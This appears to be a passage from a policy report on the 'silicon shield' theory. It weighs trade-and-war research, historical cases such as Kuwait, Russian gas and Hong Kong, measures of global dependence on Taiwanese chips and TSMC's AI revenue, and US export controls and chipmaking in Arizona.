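The finding that trade with the rest of the world raises the risk of conflict held up in nearly every version of the analysis. The finding that trade between two countries keeps the peace, which matters more for the silicon shield, was weaker. It was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level in Martin and colleagues' preferred regression, and they attributed this to poor trade data for countries in conflict. Several later studies supported the finding, but one that modelled the start of a dispute separately from its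 escalation found no significant effect.

Even a solid result would transfer poorly to Taiwan. The data are totals for all imports, so a dollar spent on fruit counts as much as a dollar spent on processors. The model also assumes that other countries stay neutral, so it cannot test whether dependence on chips would bring the United States into a war. *Trade and/or war*, a summary of the research for a general audience on VoxEU, suggests that globalisation may make a war between two large coalitions less likely, since neither could easily replace the lost trade elsewhere. A war over Taiwan could become a war of that kind, but the summary acknowledges that this part of the argument could not be tested.

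*Militarism and globalization*, a critical review, points to another of the model's assumptions, that a war between two countries does fairly little harm to their trade with everyone else. This may be reasonable for a border clash but seems doubtful for a war around Taiwan, which would probably bring sanctions and disrupt much of China's shipping. China would then also risk losing trade with the rest of the world. That trade might therefore restrain Beijing, which is the opposite of what the model predicts.

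### Putting numbers on particular countries

Thoenig (2024), in *Trade in the shadow of war*, a handbook chapter, used a later version of the theory to estimate the risk for particular pairs of countries. In this version, the chance that a dispute ends without war is

**s = [(C₁ + C₂ + v₁ + v₂) / η]²**

with a maximum of 1. C₁ and C₂ are what the two countries would lose economically in a war, as a percentage of consumption. The v terms are what peace is worth to each country apart from economics, and are negative if it would rather fight. The last term, η, measures how uncertain the leaders are about each other's true costs. Thoenig set η at 16.3 and both v terms at zero, and used trade figures for 2018.

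| Countries | Loss to the first | Loss to the second | Chance that a dispute ends peacefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and United States | 7.9% | 10.0% | 100% |
| Russia and Ukraine | 6.9% | 8.9% | 94% |
| India and Pakistan | 6.8% | 7.1% | 73% |
| Israel and Egypt | 4.9% | 5.9% | 44% |

Thoenig did not calculate figures for China and Taiwan. The nearest pair is China and the United States. A preference for war worth just 1.6 per cent of consumption, counting both countries together, would be enough to bring their chance of peace below 100 per cent. Beijing's attachment to Taiwan could easily be worth more than that.

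Lost trade also accounts for little of these estimated losses. Thoenig assumed that war would cut each country's productivity by 8 per cent, so nearly all of China's 7.9 per cent loss comes from destruction, and lost trade adds nothing on balance. For the United States, lost trade adds about two percentage points. He warned that his simplified model leaves out the links between industries, which could matter for technologies such as advanced chips. The economic loss from going without them could be much larger.

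The other pairs help show how far to trust the method. Israel and Egypt rank as the most dangerous pair in the table, yet they have been at peace since 1979. Ukraine's expected loss from a war with Russia fell from 18 per cent of consumption in the mid-1990s to under 9 per cent in 2018, as it traded more with other countries. War did follow, but the estimated chance of a peaceful outcome was 100 per cent until 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, and still 94 per cent in 2018, four years before the full-scale invasion. Loss of trade can therefore have been only a small part of the war's cause.

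Conflict also reduced trade. Russia's share of Ukrainian exports fell from 25.7 per cent in 2012 to 9.9 per cent in 2016, according to research Thoenig cites on the effects of the 2014 conflict. Countries that expect to fight each other trade less, so a fall in trade before a war may be a result of the dispute rather than a cause of the war.

*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) presents a newer model that includes the supply chains Thoenig left out. In the model, when the United States raises tariffs on Chinese goods, it becomes less vulnerable to a war with China and can bargain harder. But both countries then have less reason to compromise, so the risk of war rises. In the VoxTalks interview *The Safety Paradox*, Isabelle Méjean estimated that a 20-point rise in tariffs, roughly what the first Trump administration imposed, raises the probability of war by 2 per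 cent. That is a modest effect for such a broad policy. Like the earlier models, this one treats all other countries as neutral, so it cannot include a protector.

### Fighting near maritime choke points

Gallea and Rohner (2021), in *Globalization Mitigates the Risk of Conflict Caused by Strategic Territory*, studied fighting near straits, capes and other narrow passages on the world's shipping routes, which outsiders have an interest in protecting. They divided the map into 64,818 squares, each 55 kilometres across, and recorded conflict in each square for every year from 1989 to 2018, for about 1.9 million observations in total.

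When world trade was low, places near choke points had more fighting than places further away. Being 1,100 kilometres closer raised the likelihood of conflict by a quarter of its normal level. Once world trade exceeded about 53.4 per cent of world output, places near choke points were safer than others. The two economists suggest on their project website, *Globalization & Conflict*, that major powers step in to keep the routes open when they have enough trade at stake. They give the example of France and the Netherlands, which sent frigates to the Strait of Hormuz in early 2020 to protect merchant ships.

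Gallea and Rohner's finding is the best statistical support for the idea that dependence attracts protectors, and it might apply directly to Taiwan, because *Systemic impacts of disruptions at maritime chokepoints* ranks the Taiwan Strait among the three most important choke points by the value of trade passing through. However, world trade has only one value each year, so Gallea and Rohner had only 30 values of their most important variable, no matter how many squares they drew. Anything else that changed steadily over those decades could have produced the same reversal. In addition, most armed conflicts in that period were civil wars, and sending a frigate to escort tankers is much easier than fighting China.

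A pause would do little to weaken this kind of protection, because it would reduce one category of trade while container ships and tankers kept sailing through the strait.

### Kuwait and oil

Most writers on Taiwan argue from single cases, and none of the usual cases involves one small territory that makes most of the world's supply of a vital product. There is also no large set of similar wars to study, since Thoenig counts fewer than 150 wars between states since 1815. When dependence prevents a war, there is usually nothing to record, so the known cases overrepresent failures of deterrence.

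Addison compared Taiwan with Kuwait in his original article on the silicon shield, and the comparison is still popular. Defense Priorities quotes a commentator who likens control of advanced chipmaking to control of the oil supply in the twentieth century. In 1990 the industrial countries depended on oil from the Persian Gulf. The United States led a coalition that drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, even though no treaty obliged it to defend the country. To that extent the case supports Addison.

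But Kuwait's oil had not deterred Iraq from invading. Iraq's government was deep in debt from its war with Iran and wanted Kuwait's oil income, so the oil that led other countries to rescue Kuwait had also attracted the invasion. Saddam Hussein either did not expect the Americans to fight or thought he could withstand them. If Taiwan's chips worked as Kuwait's oil did, the island could hope to be liberated after an invasion, which would be much worse than deterring one.

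The Gulf War is a poor comparison for Taiwan in other ways too. Oil from one country can replace oil from another, and Saudi Arabia and other producers made up most of the lost Iraqi and Kuwaiti exports within months. The US government was more worried that Iraq would go on to threaten Saudi Arabia than about losing those exports. The coalition also had more than five months to assemble its forces before attacking Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells, but Kuwait was exporting oil again by the summer of 1991. Countries defending Taiwan would have much less time, face a much stronger opponent and need to protect factories that are far more fragile than oil wells.

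### Russian energy before 2022

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union bought more than 40 per cent of its imported gas from Russia, and energy sales provided a large share of the Russian government's income. Both sides stood to lose heavily from a break, but Russia invaded anyway. Many people have concluded that trade can't be counted on to restrain a government with strong political aims.

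Pham and Scholten see Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a failure only of ordinary trade to prevent war. They argue that Russia redirected its energy exports with manageable disruption, and that what it could capture in Ukraine (farmland, gas, and neon, which chipmakers use) was the old kind of resource that an army can seize. Their point about exports is more convincing for oil than for gas. Tankers that had sailed to Europe could go to India, but the pipelines could not move. Russia kept fighting even though the state gas company Gazprom reported its first annual loss in more than twenty years for 2023.

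Europe's dependence on Russian gas in 2022 differs from dependence on Taiwanese chips because Russia, the supplier, was also the attacker. Its leaders may have thought that Europe needed the gas too badly to respond firmly, in which case European dependence made the invasion look less risky. In a war over Taiwan, the supplier would be the victim, and Taiwan's protectors would have to defend their source of chips rather than give it up. Their position would resemble Europe's only after a conquest, if China controlled the fabs and could offer chips to countries that stayed out.

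Russia's invasion of Ukraine is more directly relevant to the version of the shield in which China fears for its own supply, and the evidence is discouraging. Russia claimed its neighbour's territory and accepted large economic losses to pursue that claim. Nobody knows whether it would have invaded if it had foreseen those losses. Thoenig calculated that a fully credible threat of sanctions by every other country would have raised the chance of a peaceful settlement between Russia and Ukraine from 94 to 100 per cent, but he acknowledged that governments find such threats hard to make credible and that some countries would not join in. The United States and its allies threatened severe sanctions in the months before the invasion, but the threats did not prevent it.

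### Hong Kong's economic value

Of these cases, only Hong Kong involves the Chinese government's own choices. Denny Roy of the East-West Center recalls in Asia Times that in the early 1980s many observers expected China to renew Britain's lease on the New Territories, the larger part of the colony, because Hong Kong under British rule made so much money for China. Beijing took Hong Kong back in 1997 anyway, and from 2020 it dismantled the city's civil liberties despite the risk to business. Roy concludes that Beijing puts the security of the regime above profit, and that it would go to war over Taiwan if it thought it was permanently losing the island, whatever happened to the chips. He still thinks the shield discourages a war for now.

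China depended on Hong Kong as a port, a source of investment and a way to raise money abroad. That dependence seems to have affected how Beijing took control, if not whether it did. In 1984 Beijing promised to leave Hong Kong's capitalist system in place for fifty years. It broke with much of the political side of that arrangement only after the city had become less important to it. Hong Kong's economy was about 18 per cent of the size of China's in 1997 and under 3 per cent in 2020. Supporters of the silicon shield idea could cite this as a case where Beijing became harsher once it had less to lose, but it is impossible to tell from a single city whether that was the reason, because so much else changed over those years, including China's leader and the mass protests of 2019.

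Beijing did not have to fight in either year. Britain had agreed to leave, no other country offered to defend the city, and the foreign penalties in 2020 were mild. China could also expect to keep most of what made Hong Kong valuable, and the banks and stock exchange stayed open. The case is therefore decent evidence that Beijing will accept moderate economic losses to control territory it claims, but it doesn't show whether Beijing would accept very large ones.

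### Earlier crises over Taiwan

In 1958, when China shelled the Taiwanese-held island of Kinmen, the American navy escorted supply ships towards it. In 1995 and 1996, China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. TSMC was then still behind the leading American and Japanese chipmakers, so Washington evidently acted for other reasons, and a fall in demand for chips would not remove them.

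By August 2022, the world depended heavily on TSMC. After Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei that month, China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan and practised a blockade. China's own dependence on Taiwanese chips did not prevent the exercises, but they lasted only days and chip shipments continued.

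## Measuring the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips

The world's dependence on Taiwan's chips varies partly with what customers could buy instead and how long they would have to wait for it. This makes dependence harder to measure than Taiwan's share of the chip market or TSMC's revenue, which are the usual starting points for arguments about the silicon shield.

### Where the 90 per cent figure comes from

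Writers often say that Taiwan makes 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips. The figure probably comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip industry's trade body. According to the report, Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity to make logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) with processes below 10 nanometres in 2019, and South Korea had the other 8 per cent.

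BCG's *Establishing Leadership in Advanced Logic Technology* later rounded the figure to 90 per cent. Other organisations kept the number but changed what it referred to. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, written around 2023, states that TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the leading-edge chips used for AI and quantum computing. The original figure was for Taiwan's share of factory capacity, not one company's share of output. In May 2026 the Stimson Center still put Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at about 90 per cent, without giving a source.

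By then BCG and the SIA had published a much lower number. Their *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) put Taiwan at 69 per cent of capacity below 10 nanometres in 2022 and South Korea at 31 per cent, as Kelly Le reported in the South China Morning Post. Samsung's expansion probably explains most of the change, but it is hard to be sure because so much depends on definitions. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* points out that the count left out Intel, apparently because it treated the "Intel 7" process as 10-nanometre. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) included Intel with TSMC and Samsung as the three companies able to make chips below 10 nanometres at commercial scale.

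Broader definitions give Taiwan a smaller share. A Taiwanese government paper, *Taiwan and the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2023), gives the island's share of all foundry revenue, and TechSpot's *Taiwan controls almost half of the global foundry capacity* reports an older forecast for 2025 by the research firm TrendForce. The best figure for AI accelerators is still close to 90 per cent. It refers to TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips, and Fortune (2025) attributed it to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

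| What the figure counts | Process | Year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's logic capacity (BCG) | Below 10 nm | 2019 | 92% |
| Taiwan's logic capacity (BCG and SIA) | Below 10 nm | 2022 | 69% |
| Taiwan's logic capacity (Tom's Hardware) | 10–22 nm | 2022 | 40% |
| Taiwan's logic capacity (Tom's Hardware) | 28 nm and older | 2022 | 30% |
| Taiwan's foundry revenue (government paper) | All | 2022 | 65% |
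| Taiwan's foundry capacity (TechSpot) | 16 nm and below | 2025 forecast | 58% |
| Taiwan's foundry capacity (TechSpot) | All | 2025 forecast | 44% |
| TSMC's output of the most advanced AI chips (Fortune) | Mostly 5 nm generation | Early 2025 | Nearly 90% |

So the 90 per cent figure was already wrong for Taiwan's share of capacity below 10 nanometres in 2022. The share today could be above or below 69 per cent, because TSMC has expanded in Taiwan, but TSMC, Intel and SMIC, China's largest foundry, have also started making such chips outside Taiwan.

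The figure still looks about right for AI accelerators. TSMC makes the data-centre accelerators that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. It counts Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 chips in its 5-nanometre generation, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. TSMC's share is slightly larger than Taiwan's, since its first Arizona fab can also make accelerator wafers. But TSMC said on its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it was still applying for permits to build its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona.

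Capacity figures also make Samsung look like a better substitute than it is. A fab with the right machines counts as advanced capacity even if too many of its chips are defective or few customers want to use it.

### What TSMC earns from AI

TSMC groups its sales by what the chips are for. Its largest category is high-performance computing (HPC). TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter* (2025) notes that HPC includes processors for laptops, desktop computers and game consoles as well as AI chips. The category is therefore broader than AI, although people often treat it as a measure of AI. TSMC publishes a narrower figure for AI accelerators only occasionally.

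The latest quarterly results, for July to September 2026, appear in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese translation of TSMC's earnings call published on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The dollar amounts for each category in the table below are calculated from TSMC's percentages.

| | 2022 | 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $76bn | $122bn | $46.7bn |
| HPC | 41% ($31bn) | 58% ($71bn) | 68% ($32bn) |
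| Smartphones | 39% ($30bn) | 29% ($35bn) | 21% ($10bn) |
| AI accelerators | Not published | "High-teens" per cent (about $22bn) | Not published |

TSMC now earns as much from high-performance computing in three months as it did in all of 2022. That year ended in a slump, with TSMC (2022) expecting flat fourth-quarter sales of around $20 billion because customers were working through unsold stock.

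The earliest useful figure for AI accelerators is from July 2023, when TSMC said that AI processors for servers brought in about 6 per cent of its revenue, or roughly $4 billion a year. TSMC has since changed the definition slightly, but sales of these processors have grown about fivefold.

Of the 68 per cent of TSMC's revenue that comes from HPC, AI accelerators probably account for between about a fifth and around 40 per cent of the company's total revenue. The higher estimate assumes that the rest of HPC stayed at its 2025 average of about $12 billion a quarter, which would leave nearly $20 billion for accelerators. That is probably too high, because TSMC says that demand is also rising for network chips and for the ordinary processors that AI agents need. The lower estimate is for 2026 and assumes that accelerator sales grow only as fast as TSMC forecast in January. AI's share would be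 higher if it included the network chips and ordinary processors in AI data centres, which would have fewer buyers without AI.

TSMC forecast in January that accelerator revenue would grow by a "mid-to-high-fifties" percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, while total revenue grew by about 25 per cent a year. At those rates, accelerators would bring in more than 40 per cent of revenue in 2029. By July, AI growth was ahead of that forecast, though the company declined to give a new number, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). TSMC has also raised its forecast of total sales growth for 2026 from close to 30 per cent to 44 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

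TSMC's smartphone revenue has grown since 2022, even though its share of the company's total revenue has halved. TSMC was a very large company before the AI boom, and its sales to phone makers alone exceed any other foundry's total revenue.

### AI hardware in Taiwan's economy

Taiwan's Ministry of Finance reported exports of about $641 billion for 2025, 35 per cent more than in 2024. Nearly three-quarters came from two categories: electronic components, which are mostly chips, and computing and communications equipment, which includes AI servers. The United States bought 31 per cent of all exports, more than China and Hong Kong together. Taiwan's trade surplus was about $157 billion overall and about $150 billion with the United States. The economy grew by more than 8 per cent that year, the fastest rate since 2010.

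Official statistics have no category for AI hardware, so nobody can calculate its exact share of Taiwan's trade from them. Export figures also overstate what Taiwan earns, because a server shipped from Taiwan may contain South Korean memory and an Nvidia accelerator, and most of the accelerator's price is Nvidia's profit. The trade surplus is a better guide than total exports because it subtracts imported parts, but it also includes all of Taiwan's other trade.

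AI also affects Taiwan's security through the government's budget. TSMC made a net profit of NT$2.04 trillion (about $64 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*. TSMC expected a tax rate of 17 to 18 per cent for the year, which implies a tax bill of more than NT$400 billion for those months, most of it presumably owed in Taiwan. The government planned to spend about NT$950 billion on defence in all of 2026. Chip profits may therefore help to fund the island's defence even if the chips themselves do not deter an attack.

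### Why sales are a poor measure of dependence

A hypothetical factory makes 1,000 cars a day and sells them for $30,000 each. Every car needs a $2 chip to control its windows, and only one supplier makes that chip. The factory spends $2,000 a day on the chips, but if deliveries stop, it loses $30 million a day in sales. Measuring the factory's dependence by its spending on the chip would therefore understate it by a factor of 15,000.

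The loss is smaller if the factory has a stock of chips, if another company can make them within a few months, or if workers can make up the lost production later. Dependence therefore changes over time. A shortage of cheap chips made with an old process may be severe at first, but several companies can usually make them. Chips made with the newest processes may have no alternative supplier for years.

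Real shortages have followed this pattern. Deloitte's *Anchor of global semiconductor* (2021) describes how chip supply disruptions cut vehicle production and delayed deliveries of game consoles. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers lost production of 7.7 million vehicles in 2021. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants. Nexperia's chips often cost only a few cents, but within weeks Honda had stopped work at a factory in Mexico.

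AI accelerators are at the other extreme. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each and account for a large share of TSMC's sales, but they are equipment that their owners use for years. If deliveries from Taiwan stopped, a phone factory would run out of processors within weeks, while a data centre could keep running AI models on the accelerators it already had. AI companies would be unable to expand their computing capacity. This would badly hurt Nvidia, which would have almost nothing to sell, and the American stock market, where a few companies that buy or design AI chips make up a large part of the total value. But it would not stop production elsewhere in the economy as a shortage of car or phone chips does.

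Accelerators are also very hard to replace. Moving a chip designed for TSMC's process to Samsung requires engineers to redo much of the design and test it again. TSMC says customers now start working with it at least two to three years before production. In July 2026 it was still short of packaging capacity, and in October it said chipmaking equipment was also scarce, so other companies could not quickly build replacement fabs. The AI boom has used up the spare capacity that would have made a cut-off less damaging. By doing so, it has raised dependence even for buyers who have nothing to do with AI, since phone makers compete for the same 3-nanometre production lines.

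### What China buys and what it can make

Estimates of China's dependence vary widely with the method. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) attributes 9 per cent of revenue in the last quarter of 2025 to China, compared with 74 per cent for North America. At that rate, Chinese companies spend about $12 billion a year at TSMC. By contrast, Chinese customs figures show that China imported more than $400 billion worth of chips in 2021, roughly a third of them by value from Taiwan.

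The gap arises mainly because TSMC assigns revenue to the country where its customer is headquartered, whereas customs officers record where goods come from. When TSMC makes an iPhone processor and ships it to an assembly plant in Zhengzhou, TSMC counts the sale as American, while China counts the chip as an import. The import price of a Qualcomm chip also includes Qualcomm's profit, which TSMC's revenue does not.

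Neither number is a good measure of dependence. TSMC's figure is too low, because Chinese phone brands buy many chips that TSMC makes for Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek. The customs figure includes chips that leave China again in exported products. China would still lose the assembly work if those chips stopped coming, but that work is worth much less than the chips.

China's ability to make its own chips has changed a lot. The Council on Foreign Relations put the country's self-sufficiency in chips at about 16 per cent, against official targets of 40 per cent for 2020 and 70 per cent for 2025. Such estimates usually include foreign-owned plants in China, so Chinese firms' own share was lower. According to the Hoover Institution, by 2022 SMIC had made almost no chips below 10 nanometres for sale, apart from one for mining cryptocurrency.

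A year later the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found that SMIC had made another Huawei phone chip with a better process, close to the 5-nanometre generation. SMIC makes these chips with older equipment instead of extreme ultraviolet machines. It exposes each layer of the pattern several times, which costs more and produces more defective chips.

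China has progressed more slowly in AI accelerators, which are much larger than phone chips and so more likely to contain a defect. In June 2025 a senior American export control official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei had also relied on Taiwan more than outsiders had realised. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies for Huawei's accelerators, which Huawei had ordered through other companies in breach of export controls.

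China hardly needs Taiwan for chips made with older processes. According to Tom's Hardware, China had 33 per cent of world logic capacity at 28 nanometres and older in 2022, slightly more than Taiwan, and it has built many more such fabs since. Losing access to Taiwan's chips would therefore do most damage to China's phone, laptop and electronics assembly industries. Some Chinese companies still legally buy chips made with TSMC's newest processes, such as the 3-nanometre processor that Xiaomi designed for a phone it launched in 2025. But China already goes without most of the AI accelerators it wants, so a war would cut off little of that trade.

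This partly supports the experts who told Domino Theory that the version of the shield based on China's own supply is out of date. China would still lose a great deal if Taiwan's chips stopped arriving, but the loss would probably be a smaller share of its economy than it once was.

### American dependence and everyone else's

American companies depend on Taiwan far more directly. They account for nearly all of TSMC's North American revenue, which was about $25 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote that one building in Taiwan made Apple's most advanced chips, and that companies from Apple to General Motors would struggle to produce anything if China blockaded or invaded the island. Replacing the lost capacity would take years.

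American dependence can be measured by price increases as well as by total loss of supply. Economists at the US International Trade Commission estimated in 2023 that a disruption in Taiwan could raise the price that American manufacturers pay for logic chips by as much as 59 per cent. Buyers who couldn't afford the higher prices would go without. Nvidia could probably outbid a washing machine maker for any production line that both could use, but there are few such lines.

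AI has made the United States more dependent on Taiwan's chips in one respect that matters for the protector version of the shield. Before 2022, a cut-off would mainly have hurt people who wanted phones, computers and cars. Now it would also stop the expansion of an industry the American government considers vital to its rivalry with China. The loss to American national income might be little larger than before, but politicians may care more about it.

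Japan accounted for only about 4 per cent of TSMC's revenue at the end of 2025, but this understates its dependence on Taiwan. Japan, like Europe, also imports Taiwanese chips inside finished goods, and TSMC counts those chips as sales to whoever designed them. European and Japanese carmakers also need older processors. South Korea makes advanced chips itself, so it would be less short of processors than most countries, and Samsung might gain orders. South Korea would still suffer badly in a war because of its location and its trade with China.

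### Estimates of what a war or blockade would cost

Several organisations have tried to add all this up. In December 2022 the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that a Chinese blockade stopping all trade between Taiwan and the rest of the world would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, not counting the effects of any sanctions or military response. Chips account for most of Rhodium's total, because companies in industries that rely on them might lose as much as $1.6 trillion in revenue a year. The rest comes from other disruption to trade and finance.

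Taiwan's main foundries had revenue of $89 billion in 2022, according to the Taiwanese government paper. On Rhodium's figures, each dollar of foundry sales therefore supported about $18 of sales by other companies. The ratio shows how far dependence can exceed sales, but it overstates the harm to national income. A phone company that loses a $1,000 sale also avoids buying several hundred dollars' worth of parts, so adding its lost sales to those of its suppliers counts the same money twice.

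The Institute for Economics and Peace, an Australian think tank, estimated in 2023 that a blockade would cost the world $2.7 trillion in its first year. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics, the research arm of the financial news company, published much larger estimates for a year-long blockade and for a war in which China invades and the United States fights. It estimated that the war would cost about $10 trillion.

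| Scenario | World output | Taiwan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade, Institute for Economics and Peace | −2.8% | Almost −40% | −7% |
| Blockade, Bloomberg Economics | −5% | −12.2% | −8.9% |
| War, Bloomberg Economics | −10.2% | −40% | −16.7% |

Bloomberg expected the American economy to shrink by 6.7 per cent in a war and 3.3 per cent in a blockade. South Korea would lose about 23 per cent of its output in a war, more than China would.

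Bloomberg based its estimate of Taiwan's loss in a war on what recent wars had done to other economies. It assumed that the world would lose Taiwan's chips, that China would lose most of its trade with the United States and its allies, and that financial markets would fall sharply. It also looked at which industries use the chips directly, and these produce 5.6 per cent of world output, or nearly $6 trillion.

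That last figure gives a rough limit on how much of the total could be due to chips. If every one of those industries shut down for a year, the direct loss would be 5.6 per cent of world output, a little over half of Bloomberg's 10.2 per cent. The true direct share must be smaller, since many of them could keep going with chips from elsewhere, although some of their customers would lose output too. The rest of the loss would come from disrupted trade and finance and from the fighting itself. Chips therefore account for most of Rhodium's estimate but not Bloomberg's, mainly because Rhodium left out most of the other damage.

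These totals are all imprecise. The two blockade estimates for Taiwan itself differ by a factor of three, although they describe similar events. Economists have also misjudged the effects of disrupted trade before. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected the war and sanctions to shrink Russia's economy by 8.5 per cent that year, but it shrank by less than 2 per cent, partly because Russia found other customers and suppliers. Advanced chips would be much harder to replace than most of what Russia lost.

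The estimates also predate most of the growth in AI. The cost of a war has not necessarily risen in proportion to TSMC's revenue, which will be about two and a half times as high in 2026 as in 2023. Much of the new revenue comes from accelerators, and losing the supply of new ones would slow growth more than it would cut current output. The damage through financial markets could easily be greater than Bloomberg assumed, because investors have since put so much money into AI.

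For Beijing, the makeup of the total matters more than its size. In a war with the United States, most of China's own loss (L in the formula for its gain from attacking) would come from lost trade with rich countries, which it would suffer even if Taiwan made no chips. Chips would be a larger part of L in a conflict that stayed limited to Taiwan, where China could hope to keep its other trade.

All these estimates assume that Taiwan's shipments stop. If Beijing imposed a quarantine but let most shipments through, the cost to the world and to China might be a small fraction of Rhodium's $2 trillion estimate. Governments that received their chips on time would then have little economic reason to send a navy.

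## What happened when dependence was deliberately reduced, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020 the United States has tried to reduce dependence on Taiwan's chips in two ways. Export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying many of the best ones, and a mix of grants, tariffs and pressure persuaded TSMC to start making some of them in Arizona. If the silicon shield works, China should have become bolder once it could buy fewer Taiwanese chips, because it had less to lose from a war. The United States would also have less to lose as TSMC's American production grew, so its support for Taiwan should have weakened.

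Social scientists call a test like this a natural experiment. It works best when the cause of the change is unrelated to the outcome under study, as when an earthquake closes a factory. The American policies fall well short of that standard, because Washington adopted them out of worry about China, and the same worry influences arms sales and military exercises. A very large effect might still show up in the record.

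### Cutting off China's access

On 15 May 2020 the US Commerce Department announced that foundries using American equipment, which meant all the advanced ones, would need a licence to make Huawei-designed chips. Huawei was then TSMC's second-largest customer, with about 14 per cent of its revenue. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei and made its last shipments to the company that September. China's share of TSMC's revenue fell from about 20 per cent in 2019 to 10 per cent in 2021. But Apple, AMD and others took up the capacity Huawei had used, and TSMC's total revenue grew by more than 60 per cent over the same two years.

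In October 2022 Washington extended the restrictions from one company to all of China. It banned sales to China of AI accelerators above a certain performance and of the equipment to make them. Nvidia designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and a year later Washington banned those too. China's share of Taiwan's chip exports fell from 61.2 per cent in 2020 to 53.8 per cent in 2023, according to ISDP's *The Silicon Shield Erosion*, which attributes the decline partly to China's own growing production.

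President Trump then partly reversed the policy. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much faster chip than any it could legally sell there before. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the Commerce Department considered applications one by one from January and approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance. TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia had to bring them into the United States and pay a 25 per cent tariff before it could send them to China.

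Few of the H200 chips that the United States licensed for sale to China arrived, and the main obstacle was Beijing. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. The first shipments reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences. The United States was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November, Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China.

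A new American rule that took effect two days after Nvidia's announcement tightened the controls again. Data centres in other countries now need a licence to use restricted chips if they provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also makes it harder for a foundry to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is harmless. That should make it more difficult to order processors from TSMC through other companies, as Huawei did.

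The chips in Hong Kong are probably the best evidence on how much Beijing fears losing Taiwan's AI chips. Washington had approved the sales and Chinese companies wanted the chips, but Beijing kept most of them out because it wanted to depend less on American technology. A government that turns these chips away in peacetime is unlikely to avoid a war for fear of losing them. Beijing may not trust Washington to keep selling, which would fit Copeland's theory that expected trade matters more than current trade. Even so, access to AI accelerators can't be restraining China much at the moment. The episode is weaker evidence about phone and laptop processors, most of which China still buys without restriction.

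### How much production has moved

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab, a planned $12 billion investment, on the same day that Washington announced the Huawei rule, so nobody can fully separate the effects of the two policies. In August 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act offered a tax credit and $39 billion in grants for factories in the United States, and TSMC later won a $6.6 billion grant. Trump preferred tariffs to grants. By March 2025 TSMC had raised its planned American investment to $165 billion.

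In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed in a television interview that the United States make half of the advanced chips it needs and leave Taiwan the other half. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that her negotiators had not discussed a 50-50 split and would not agree to one. In January 2026 the two governments reached a trade deal that did not include such a split. The United States lowered its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 per cent. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government promised $250 billion in credit to support them, according to the Stimson Center. The Trump administration still wants American factories to meet 40 per cent of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term. Taiwan has called moving 40 per cent of its chip capacity "impossible".

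In July TSMC pledged another $100 billion. Taiwan's government responded that it would work to keep the company's newest technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026).

Arizona can do less than the money promised suggests. In early 2026, only one of the six fabs that TSMC had planned there was running. It uses a 4-nanometre process, a refined version of the 5-nanometre generation, and its customers include Apple and Nvidia. The process is good enough for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, but Arizona has had no advanced packaging plant, so the wafers have had to go to Taiwan for packaging before the chips could be used. In 2024 Kristy Hsu told Domino Theory that the Arizona fabs would supply less than 5 per cent of American demand.

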